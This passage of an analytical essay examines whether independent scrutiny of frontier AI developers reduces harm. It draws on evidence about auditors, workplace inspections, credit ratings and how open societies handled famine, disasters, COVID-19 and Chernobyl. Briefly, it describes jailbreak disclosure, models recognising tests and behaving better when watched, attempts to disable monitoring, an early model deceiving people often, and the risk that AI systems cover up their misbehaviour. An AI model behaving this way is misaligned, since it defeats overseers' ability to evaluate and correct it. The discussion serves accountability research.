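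The index also compares companies with their own past promises. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to certain dangers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) led with this finding. Outsiders could document the retreat because the companies had published their pledges. But publicity did not stop the retreat, and a company that expects such criticism may make vaguer promises.

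The Future of Life Institute's information-sharing grade has ten indicators, including whether a company answered the institute's own questionnaire and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute had organised. The grade does not measure compliance with the law, and a company could publish excellent test results and still lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy. The institute also acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that their official reports are true. Readers can use a scorecard based on public documents to see which companies disclose more, but not to detect convincing lies.

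### The legal risks of testing without permission

Unlike an auditor, who works under a contract with the developer, a researcher who tests a public model uninvited has only the terms of service that every user accepts. The company can close the researcher's account for breaking them. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), by Gary Marcus and Reid Southen, describes how Midjourney banned Southen after he showed that its AI image generator could reproduce frames from well-known films.

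American law adds to the risk. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue over it. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, and the Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research. However, that policy does not stop companies from suing, and it may not protect research on bias or deception, which are not security flaws in the usual sense. Copyright law also restricts bypassing the technical locks on software. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend an exemption for research on AI bias and similar problems, mainly because it thought the real obstacle was companies' control of their own platforms.

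*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, details the safe harbour that researchers requested in March 2024. The legal part would protect researchers from lawsuits only if they follow rules for reporting flaws. The technical part would protect their accounts from bans. Because a researcher probing for dangerous answers looks much like a criminal seeking them, Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vouch for researchers, and that companies should offer a fair appeal against bans. They report that OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to academic work on model safety, although the scope remained unclear.

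Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where researchers were still asking for such protection. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, which works on security law, argued that the law should explicitly cover research on AI problems other than security. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said researchers also lacked settled rules on whom to tell about a flaw. If many companies build products on one faulty model, telling only its developer leaves those companies exposed, but telling them all makes a leak more likely.

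Companies have since given researchers more freedom through bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding flaws. Meta's bounty covers some catastrophic risks, according to the Future of Life Institute, and Anthropic used one to test Fable 5's safeguards. But the company running a bounty decides which flaws count, and it may require researchers to keep quiet about them. A bounty therefore gives researchers less freedom than the general promise that Longpre and colleagues wanted.

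### Does publication help attackers and rivals?

The strongest objection to publication is that dangerous people read the results too. A full account of a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to ignore its safeguards, gives readers instructions for repeating it. Test questions about biological weapons can contain knowledge that evaluators want to keep from terrorists. Publication can also ruin a test, because developers may train later models on the published questions, deliberately or not. ISED therefore recommends keeping some questions private, and warns that the private share may have to be large.

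Rivals and hostile states can learn from a published conclusion even without the details behind it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview could independently find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. The company did not release the model to the public, but gave it to selected partners to strengthen their defences. Even so, any competing laboratory or intelligence agency could learn from the announcement that such a model was possible, which might encourage them to invest in one.

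Publication also warned the many organisations that run vulnerable software and were not among Anthropic's partners. Rivals were likely to find the same abilities in their own models as those models improved, so secrecy would mostly have gained time. The value of that time depends on how people use it. A few weeks in which software makers repair the worst flaws could be very valuable, but a year of secrecy in which nobody prepares would leave the public worse off.

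Graded disclosure tries to keep most of the benefit of publication while reducing the danger. ISED recommends giving different amounts of detail to developers, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the public. Suppose a tester finds a jailbreak that gets a model to give usable weapons instructions in 30 of 100 attempts. The tester could divide the evidence like this:

| Audience | What it receives |
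|---|---|
| The developer | The prompts and the model's full answers, so that it can repair the safeguards |
| Government testers and a few vetted evaluators | The same material under secure conditions, so that they can confirm the result and try the prompts on other companies' models |
| The public | The model's version, the success rate with its range of about 22 to 40 percent, how the tester graded the answers, whether the developer has fixed the problem, and a note that the prompts are secret because they would help attackers |

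Publishing an evaluation's conclusion while withholding the details works well for jailbreaks, since the public needs to know that the safeguards failed but does not need the prompts. It works less well when the conclusion itself is secret, as it may be when a company finds a way to speed up its research.

Graded disclosure also requires a good deal of trust. Readers of the jailbreak report would have to believe that the tester graded the answers competently and withheld nothing that would change the conclusion, and that the vetted evaluators checked the evidence. Readers of METR's redacted 2026 assessment of Anthropic are in much the same position. An honest, specific note about what is missing helps them judge how much they are taking on trust. They need less trust if a second evaluator, whom the developer did not choose, has seen everything, or if the tester publishes the prompts once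 they no longer work.

### Critics choose their own questions

Commissioned evaluators usually start from a claim the developer wants to establish. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes their role as providing further evidence for claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. This evidence is valuable, but it doesn't answer questions that nobody thought to ask or that the developer would rather avoid.

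Before Fable 5 was released, METR tested how well the underlying model could automate AI research, and its results agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the model remained well below the company's engineers. Critics who read the Fable 5 card asked whether Anthropic should secretly give some customers worse answers, and whether one company should decide who gets help with AI research. They needed no contract to raise these questions, and Anthropic had no right to redact what they wrote.

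Unpaid critics have weaknesses that a good auditor does not. They see only public evidence, and many have interests of their own. Lambert, for instance, builds open models, and Anthropic's policy threatened his access to a tool he used for that work. Critics also follow public attention. A hidden restriction affecting 0.03 percent of traffic caused an uproar within hours, while the number of items in a hallucination test rarely interests anyone but specialists.

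## Does independent scrutiny make dangerous activities safer?

An audit or a leak can expose a hazard without anyone removing it. Nobody has run an experiment on whether outside scrutiny reduces harm from AI, but economists have tested scrutiny in factories, workplaces and public works, where they could measure the harm directly.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit yearly audits by outside firms. Each plant normally hires and pays its own auditor. An audit firm may work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and it can lose its licence for filing false reports. However, plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

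*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that changed this system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the readings. In the second year, the researchers paid more to auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers'.

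At plants that kept the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit. The reform cut such false reports by 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from better incentives rather than better auditors.

The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because honest audits reduced pollution only where plants had reason to fear the consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was just over the limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit.

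The size of the effect is uncertain, because a few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of it. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11. They also can't be certain which part of the reform mattered most, although auditors reported sharply higher pollution when the bonus for accuracy began.

### Inspections and publicity

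Government workplace inspections also seem to help, though less dramatically. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces selected at random for inspection with 409 similar ones that were not selected. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percent to more than 15 percent.

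The inspectors chose workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know which others could have been chosen, so they had to find comparable ones themselves. In a review with the same title, the U.S. Department of Labor therefore gives a moderate rating to the evidence that inspections caused the improvement.

The same three researchers later studied a true lottery among 13,251 workplaces, run by the federal safety agency OSHA. According to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, the workplaces OSHA drew had 3 percent fewer serious injuries than the rest, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. This comparison understates the effect of an inspection, because OSHA never reached a fifth of the workplaces it drew and inspected about a quarter of those it didn't draw within three years. The published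 version, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates that each inspection led to 9 percent fewer serious injuries over five years. It also found that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where inspections would prevent the most.

Publicity may do more than inspection alone. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose fines exceeded a cutoff, usually $40,000. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) compared cases just above and just below the cutoff. It found that a single press release improved safety at other workplaces as much as 210 extra inspections would have. In a 2017 draft of the paper, the improvement appeared only in areas with strong labour unions, which suggests that employers feared what organised workers would do with the news.

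Johnson's result is the best evidence here that scrutiny works better where people are free to publish and organise. But areas with strong unions differ from others in many ways, so the unions may not explain the whole difference. The workers in these cases could also demand higher pay or leave, while most people whom an AI catastrophe would harm have no such power over the developer.

### Officials or citizens?

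An experiment in Indonesia gives less support to public participation. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a road with public money. To measure theft, engineers dug samples out of the finished roads, estimated the actual cost of materials and labour, and compared this with the village's accounts. On average, about 24 percent of the money was missing.

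In villages that Olken picked at random, government auditors announced in advance that they would audit the project, which raised the chance of an audit from the usual 4 percent to 100 percent. Missing spending fell by about 8 percentage points. In a separate test, Olken's team handed out hundreds of invitations to the public meetings where officials accounted for the money, and in some villages added anonymous comment forms. Attendance rose by about 40 percent, but the average effect on missing spending was too small to distinguish from zero.

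The invitations reduced theft of wages, but not of rock, sand and gravel, which made up most of the cost. Olken suggests that villagers fought for wages they were personally owed, but left checking the gravel to others because each gained only a little from a better road. The comment forms reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them. When neighbourhood heads distributed them, they seem to have favoured villagers who would comment positively.

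This result is awkward for an argument that stresses public freedoms, because the most effective monitors were civil servants, whom dictatorships also employ. But the auditors read their findings aloud at open village meetings, and since prosecutions were rare, village officials mainly had to fear their neighbours' reaction. Olken estimates that audits reduced missing spending to about 6 percent where the village head faced re-election within two years. No village had a secret audit, so the experiment cannot show how well audits would work without an audience or an election.

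*Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020) reanalysed Olken's data and found that citizen participation substantially reduced missing spending, but only in villages without a government audit. Official inspection of frontier AI is still rare, so public scrutiny of it may help more than Olken's average result suggests.

Catastrophic AI risk is more like the gravel case than the wages case. Everyone has a stake in it, but no single person gains much by checking a long system card. The freedom to found and fund organisations that pay experts to do the checking may therefore matter more than mass participation.

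Audits can also push misconduct elsewhere. In the audited Indonesian villages, the auditors did not examine who was hired, and relatives of officials became more likely to get paid work building the road. An AI developer could similarly improve whatever evaluators measure and take more risk in how it uses models internally.

### The credit ratings of mortgage securities

Paid assurance failed badly before the 2008 financial crisis. Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In the early twentieth century investors paid for the ratings, but by the 1970s the three dominant agencies had begun charging debt issuers instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies and Their Regulation* (2010). An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another.

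In the years before the crisis, banks bundled risky home loans into securities and wanted the top grade, AAA, for as many as possible. Senator Carl Levin, whose subcommittee investigated the rating agencies, said in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin* (2010) that the three largest doubled their revenue between 2002 and 2007, mostly by rating such complex products. Bankers pressed the agencies to take resistant analysts off their deals. One analyst at Standard & Poor's complained of having to "massage" the figures on risky mortgages "to preserve market share". In July 2006 the agency adopted a stricter model for mortgage securities, but did not use it to recheck securities it had already rated.

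Historically, investments rated AAA had an expected loss below 0.05 percent. In 2006, banks issued AAA securities backed by subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers), and by 2010 rating agencies had downgraded 93 percent of those securities to junk.

Conflict of interest was not the only cause. Levin acknowledged that the agencies had little data on how the new kinds of mortgage would perform, so an agency paid by investors might have made some of the same mistakes. But Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of how two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors, rated the same companies. The ratings differed most where the agency paid by issuers seemed to have more business at stake.

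### Who chooses and pays AI evaluators?

METR says it takes no money from frontier AI companies, so it avoids the rating agencies' most obvious problem. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months. But an evaluator that depends on a developer for access has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if the developer doesn't pay it.

The fund proposed in Tech Policy Press would change who chooses the assessors as well as who pays them. Each company would contribute about 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or $10 million to $50 million at 2025 spending levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, select the assessors and move them to a different company after a set period. The proposal also includes a protected channel for assessors to report interference.

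| | Gujarat before the reform | Gujarat's reform | METR's work at Anthropic | Proposed AI fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | The fund |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | METR's donors | AI companies, through the fund |
| Who repeats the measurements? | Almost nobody | Engineering colleges, for 20 percent of readings | Nobody routinely | Not specified |
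| Who can act on a bad result? | The state regulator | The state regulator | Mainly Anthropic, unless it has broken a law | Mainly the company, unless it has broken a law |

Gujarat's experience suggests rotating assessors would not be enough. The state already limited how long an audit firm could serve the same plant, but false reports were still common. A fund could also pay a second team to redo a random sample of each assessor's tests, which would cost little.

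The random assignment would be harder to copy. In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 audit firms were active in the market, whereas few organisations have the skill and security to examine a frontier model. A fund might have to train new evaluators before it had much choice among them.

### Do evaluators belong to one circle?

Shared beliefs and friendships can compromise an evaluator, just as money can. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the leading AI companies. Critics have singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has long supported work on AI risk. A lead investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined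 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee also recently left for METR.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) adds that many AI safety organisations employ former staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, accept free access to AI models for their research, and take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Sceptics in the industry say that METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to Anthropic's competitors.

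METR points to its funding and says Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials also told Curi that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well placed to judge what models can do.

These answers address concerns about money and timing better than concerns about shared beliefs. People who all fear the same catastrophe may overlook other dangers or trust a company whose staff think as they do. However, the likely bias differs from that of the rating agencies, which earned more by calling risky products safe. An evaluator who believes AI could kill everyone has little reason to hide a danger, and METR has repeatedly criticised Anthropic's evidence in public.

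The alternatives have conflicts of interest too. Contractors such as Booz Allen evaluate AI systems, but for paying clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese AI companies review each other's models. Competitors would search hard for faults, but they would also have reasons to exaggerate them and to learn each other's secrets. It would be safer to have evaluators with different backgrounds repeat some of each other's work than to look for one group that everybody trusts.

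### Tests that a model can recognise

Plants in Gujarat knew the date of an audit in advance, so they could turn on their pollution controls for the day, but the engineers who repeated the readings came unannounced. AI evaluators face a similar problem when a model detects that it is being tested, because it may then behave better than it would in ordinary use.

Developers increasingly report signs that their models can detect when they are being evaluated. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, describes more of these signs than before. METR raised the same concern about Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

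As models get better at recognizing tests, good results become weaker evidence of safety, even if the evaluator is honest and has full access. A model that behaves perfectly may be doing so only because it has recognized the test. Bad results are less affected, because an attempt to disable monitoring during a test is worrying whether or not the model suspected it was being tested.

Evaluators can respond by making tests more realistic, examining a model's internal workings or watching its behaviour in real use. Watching real use comes closest to an unannounced visit, but it depends on monitoring that the model cannot evade. METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems could start to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour.

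### When a clean report does harm

Assurance can increase danger if people respond to it by taking more risk. AAA ratings helped banks sell so many mortgage securities. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied on credit rating agencies". Citigroup's chief executive told the inquiry that a very large holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

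A made-up example shows how the same thing could happen with AI. Suppose that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and that an audit catches 2 of them before release, so 8 still get through. If people rely on the released models 25 percent more because of the clean reports, and harm rises in proportion, the expected harm is the same as it would be without the audit, since 8 × 1.25 = 10. If they rely on them 50 percent more, the expected harm is higher than without the audit. An audit that caught 8 of the 10 would increase expected harm only if people came to rely on the models more than five times as much as they would without it.

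Weak audits are therefore the most likely to backfire, particularly when readers mistake them for strong ones. The Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues would help, because readers could see how much an audit could rule out. The rating agencies did the opposite when they gave new, poorly understood securities the same label as some of the world's safest debt.

There is little evidence on whether AI evaluations have this effect. METR states its doubts at length in its reviews, but a company, a customer or a minister may remember only the conclusion that the risk is very low.

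### What have outside findings changed?

Outside scrutiny has prompted some fixes. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The same year, METR recommended changes to OpenAI's experiments on the dangers of its open model gpt-oss, and later published details of the company's response. Critics also persuaded Anthropic to make the hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 visible, though this improved honesty more than safety.

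There is much less evidence that outsiders have changed a decision to release a model. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, advised against deploying an early version because it deceived people so often. Anthropic released a later version, but its staff had also found serious problems in early versions, so it might have done the same without Apollo's advice. In most other cases, outsiders cannot tell what a company would have done on its own.

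None of this evidence measures the effect of scrutiny on catastrophe. Frontier AI has not yet caused one, so nobody can count how many scrutiny has prevented. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, too few for an experiment like the ones on factories and workplaces. Even with 13,251 workplaces, researchers were unsure about a 3 percent fall in injuries.

The argument that scrutiny protects against catastrophe is therefore an inference from smaller harms. The inference is reasonable where a disaster would result from faults that also cause minor accidents, such as weak monitoring or poorly isolated test environments. Investigators can find those faults after a breach like the one at Hugging Face, and a company can repair them. The inference is much weaker for a model that behaves well in every test and causes no small accidents before a very large one.

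## Have open societies handled technological and health disasters better?

The experiments on auditors and inspectors all took place in democracies (India, Indonesia and the United States), so they cannot show how much a country's political system matters. Older hazards allow a rougher test. Famine is the best studied of these, because other researchers have kept checking a bold claim the economist Amartya Sen made about it.

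### Famine and the free press

Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, wrote that no substantial famine had ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He relied heavily on comparing India with China. In his account, India's last famine was in 1943, four years before independence from British rule. China was in many ways doing better economically, yet nearly 30 million people died in its famine of 1958–61. The Chinese government kept the policies that caused the famine for three years, while no opposition party or free newspaper could criticize them.

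Sen's explanation is mostly about incentives. Famine mainly kills poor people who have lost their income, and a government can restore that income cheaply, for example by hiring them on public works. A government that faces elections and hostile newspapers can hardly avoid doing so. The press also tells rulers what is happening, and Mao Zedong seems to have felt the lack of that information. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, quotes his remark after the famine that "without democracy you have no understanding of what is happening down below".

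The historical count mostly supports Sen. Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) lists famines since 1860 that killed at least 1,000 people, three of them in democracies. Two of those three barely count as famines in democracies. One was on a remote Alaskan island in 1878–80, and the other was in southern Sudan in 1988, during a civil war that had kept most southern districts from voting. The third was in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, where researchers disagree about whether the death rate rose at all. The World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* plots famines against a score for freedom of expression, and very few occurred in countries with above-average scores.

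Critics have found exceptions to Sen's rule, most importantly the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67. After a severe drought, farm labourers in the worst areas were eating about 1,210 calories a day, while people who farmed their own land ate 1,840. Myhrvold-Hanssen cites an official death rate of 13.9 per thousand in 1967, compared with about 10 in a normal year. In a state of roughly 50 million people, that would mean nearly 200,000 extra deaths. The figures are disputed, and Our World in Data does not count Bihar among its famines in democracies, so whether Sen's rule holds depends partly on which mortality estimates one accepts.

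Malawi had a famine in 2002 despite a free press, competing parties and a government that paid close attention to food. *The Malawi 2002 Famine* (Rubin, 2008) blames the country's worsening relations with foreign donors. Its weak government depended on them for money, which a free press could not replace.

Other exceptions involve people with little political weight. The political scientists Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer, cited by Our World in Data, argue that an elected government can gain votes by letting a small minority starve and spending the money on everyone else. The World Peace Foundation gives this as a possible reason for the famines in Bihar and Niger. People outside the country that builds an AI system have even less weight because they cannot vote there, and an AI catastrophe could kill many of them.

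Poverty and war complicate the comparison between regimes. Most of the countries on Our World in Data's list had average incomes less than half what Britain's was at the start of the industrial revolution, while most democracies have been far richer. War both causes famine and destroys press freedom.

### Newspapers and relief in Indian states

Comparing places within one democracy removes some of these problems. India's state governments hand out subsidised food when harvests fail and pay for relief after floods. *The Political Economy of Government Responsiveness* (Besley and Burgess, 2002) uses data on the 16 main states from 1958 to 1992 to test whether governments did more of both where more people read newspapers.

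A 1 percent rise in newspaper circulation was associated with 2.4 percent more public food distribution and 5.5 percent more spending on disaster relief. States with more readers also responded more strongly to shocks. When food production fell by 10 percent, a state with median circulation distributed 1 percent more food, while a state at the 75th percentile distributed about 2.3 percent more. A state's income made no detectable difference. Higher turnout at the previous election was also associated with a stronger response, and food distribution rose by about 15 percent in election years and the years before them.

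These effects are so large that circulation may partly reflect something else, such as a better educated public. But only newspapers in regional languages, which covered local disasters and which poor villagers were most likely to read, had an effect. A general difference in education would probably have produced an effect for English and Hindi papers too. Readers seem to trust party-owned papers less, so Besley and Burgess also isolated the part of circulation that reflected who owned the newspapers, and the relationship became stronger.

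This is the best evidence that a free press makes governments respond to disasters, but it measures relief spending rather than lives saved. All 16 states held elections, so it cannot show what the same newspapers would achieve under a ruler voters cannot remove. Myhrvold-Hanssen thinks newspapers might still achieve something under such a ruler, because a fairly free press helped bring relief to northern Nigeria in 1973–74, when the country was far from pluralist.

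### Deaths from earthquakes, storms and floods

In *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared 73 countries between 1980 and 2002. Rich countries had about as many natural disasters as poor ones but far fewer deaths from them. Kahn estimated that if income per head in a country of 100 million people rose from $2,000 to $14,000, about 760 fewer people would die in natural disasters each year. Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths.

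Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013), in *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, estimated the risk of losing office for 1,111 leaders between 1961 and 2004. In the most democratic countries, a year with 10,000 disaster deaths nearly doubled that risk. In the most autocratic ones, the same number of deaths had no detectable effect. Democratic leaders therefore have a selfish reason to prevent disaster deaths that autocrats seem to lack.

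Five disasters in a year raised an autocrat's risk of removal by about 20 percent, however many people died, and lowered a democratic leader's by about 7 percent. Quiroz Flores and Smith suggest that disasters crowd angry survivors together, which helps an opposition coordinate. After Cyclone Nargis hit Burma in 2008, the army broke up makeshift camps and drove survivors out of schools and monasteries. A ruler who fears this kind of coordination will ration both relief and newspapers, since both can help opponents organize.

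The statistical evidence is weaker than this account suggests. In the version of the model that produced these figures, the difference between democracies and autocracies in the effect of deaths is not statistically significant. Quiroz Flores and Smith also found that fewer people died in disasters in large-coalition countries, but the relationship disappeared when they compared each country only with its own past. Political institutions change too rarely for that comparison to be precise, so it doesn't refute the theory, but some other lasting difference between countries could explain the lower death tolls. Smith is also one of the founders of selectorate theory.

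State capacity may explain why some countries handle disasters better. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (2021) finds that countries with a larger public sector are better at preventing extreme events from doing harm, and that countries that raise more of their revenue from income tax are better at limiting the damage. Democracy and government quality also help. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* adjusts for differences in development and estimates that average flood mortality would drop by nearly half if every country had New Zealand's democracy, institutions and peace. This estimate combines the effects of all three, and the severity of armed conflict was a particularly reliable predictor of deaths.

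The data have faults too. Many of these studies use EM-DAT, an international disaster database that generally includes an event if at least 10 people died or 100 were affected. In Development's *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief* points out that a government can keep a disaster out of the database by admitting to only nine deaths. Such concealment makes secretive countries look safer than they are. But EM-DAT misses small disasters where the press is weak, which makes the average recorded disaster there look deadlier.

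Elections can also reward the wrong kind of effort. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief but not on preparedness, even though each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage. Relief is of little use if the first disaster is a catastrophe, so for AI, democracies' weak incentive to prepare matters more than how well they help survivors.

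### COVID-19 and the death counts

Every government has a reason to hide deaths in a pandemic. Wigley (2022) argues that autocrats can hide them more easily because journalists, opposition parties and civil society cannot check their numbers. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this during COVID-19 by comparing the official death toll with excess mortality, the number of deaths above what would be expected from earlier years.

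Autocracies seemed to do better than democracies in official death figures, but this advantage appeared to disappear when researchers used excess mortality and allowed for other causes. Autocracies undercounted deaths more, probably because they could restrict the press and pressure the health officials who recorded them.

Some democracies also undercounted deaths badly. The World Health Organization estimated that India had about 4.7 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, roughly ten times the official COVID-19 toll. India's government rejected the estimate, but Indian reporters had already counted bodies outside crematoria and published totals far above the official ones. Such reporting would have been dangerous in many autocracies.

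China's record is also mixed. After the failures in Wuhan, its strict controls kept deaths very low for almost three years, while more than a million Americans died. The government abruptly dropped the controls in December 2022, when many old people were not fully vaccinated. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths among people over 30 in the next two months, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 4.4 million. The government initially reported about 60,000 deaths in hospitals over the first five weeks. Regime type is therefore a better predictor of a government's honesty about COVID-19 than of its success against the disease.

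### Chernobyl's known flaws

National averages reveal little about how warnings get lost, which matters most when only specialists can see the hazard. The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986 had two dangerous features that Soviet specialists already knew about. First, the nuclear reaction sped up when the cooling water turned to steam, which raised the power further. Second, the control rods, which operators lowered to slow the reaction, had graphite sections at their lower ends. If nearly all the rods were out of the core, lowering them caused the graphite to push water out of the bottom of the core, which briefly strengthened the reaction there.

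The Soviet Union had two clear warnings. In 1975 fuel overheated and a channel burst in a reactor of the same type near Leningrad. The authorities kept the accident secret, and operators elsewhere learned little from it. In 1983 physicists starting up a reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania measured the control-rod effect directly. The design institute wrote to the other plants about it and promised to restrict how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but never did.

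On the night of the accident, Chernobyl's operators were running a delayed safety test. The power had fallen too low, and they pulled out almost all the control rods to raise it. This broke a rule, but their instructions did not explain that the rule protected them from an explosion, and they thought it was mainly for keeping the power evenly spread. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the rods started down, the power surged and the reactor blew apart within seconds.

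In August 1986, Soviet officials told a conference in Vienna that violations by the operators were the main cause of the Chernobyl accident. A court convicted five plant staff and a state nuclear inspector in 1987. By 1991, after censorship had loosened, a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator put much more of the blame on the reactor's design. An international advisory group on nuclear safety reached a similar view in its revised report, *INSAG-7* (1992).

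Secrecy clearly made the accident more likely, but an American reactor builder had similarly failed to pass on a warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers. It had not done so by March 1979, when the same sequence melted about half the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

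Three Mile Island had a strong containment building, and little radiation escaped. Seven months after the accident, a presidential commission published the story of the ignored memos, and American utilities set up an institute to share their operating experience. After Chernobyl, the Soviet Union changed the fuel and control rods in its other reactors while still publicly blaming the operators. The closed government fixed a known flaw quickly once a disaster forced it to, but it had left the flaw alone for years while only specialists knew about it.

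### Wuhan, December 2019 and January 2020

After SARS, China built a computer network that let hospitals report infectious diseases straight to the national disease control centre, bypassing local officials. In March 2019 the centre's director, George Gao, said he was confident that an outbreak like SARS would not happen again.

Doctors in Wuhan noticed the new disease within weeks. A commercial laboratory had found a new coronavirus in a patient's sample by December 27, the day the physician Zhang Jixian reported several unusual cases to local health officials. On December 30 Ai Fen, who ran the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, received a laboratory report that mentioned SARS and sent a picture of it to colleagues. The picture reached Li Wenliang, an eye doctor at the hospital, who warned former classmates in a private chat group.

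The authorities acted faster against the doctors than against the virus. On January 1 the Wuhan police announced that they had dealt with eight people for spreading rumours. Ai's hospital reprimanded her. On January 3 the police made Li sign a letter accusing him of making false statements that had disturbed public order. He caught the virus from a patient a few days later and died on February 7.

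The reporting system failed because hospitals did not use it as intended. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that they had deferred to local health officials, who kept cases out of the national system. Officials in Beijing learned of the outbreak at the end of December, after someone leaked two internal notices from Wuhan. Wuhan also adopted narrow criteria for confirming infections and announced almost no new cases during the first half of January, when the city and the province held their annual political meetings.

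National officials then caused further delays. Several government laboratories had sequenced the virus by early January, but the National Health Commission had told them not to publish without permission. The virologist Zhang Yongzhen released a sequence through an Australian colleague on January 11, and the authorities closed his laboratory the next day for "rectification". On January 14 the head of the commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most serious challenge since SARS. The public learned six days later that the virus was spreading between people.

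Shengjie Lai and colleagues (2020) used a model to estimate that China would have had about 66 percent fewer cases by the end of February if it had introduced its controls one week sooner, and 95 percent fewer if it had introduced them three weeks sooner. Three weeks before the lockdown of January 23 was January 2, the day before Li signed his letter. Officials could not have known then everything they knew on January 23, so the estimates are an upper limit on how many cases free speech could have prevented.

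Li's warning did help people in Taiwan. A health official there saw it on an online forum in the early hours of December 31, and Taiwan began inspecting passengers on flights from Wuhan that day. Other democracies had more warning and made much less use of it. By late January it was public knowledge that the virus was contagious and that China had locked down a city of 11 million people, yet the United States and most of Europe did little in February.

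### The Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima

Two of the worst technological failures of recent decades originated in countries with free newspapers and independent courts. Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's new software, MCAS, could push the nose down repeatedly when a single sensor gave a false reading.

Boeing knew far more about MCAS than pilots or regulators did. During development it made the software much more powerful without properly informing everyone at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) who needed to know. It also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The company wanted to spare airlines the expense of extra simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. The FAA had delegated much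 of the checking to Boeing employees.

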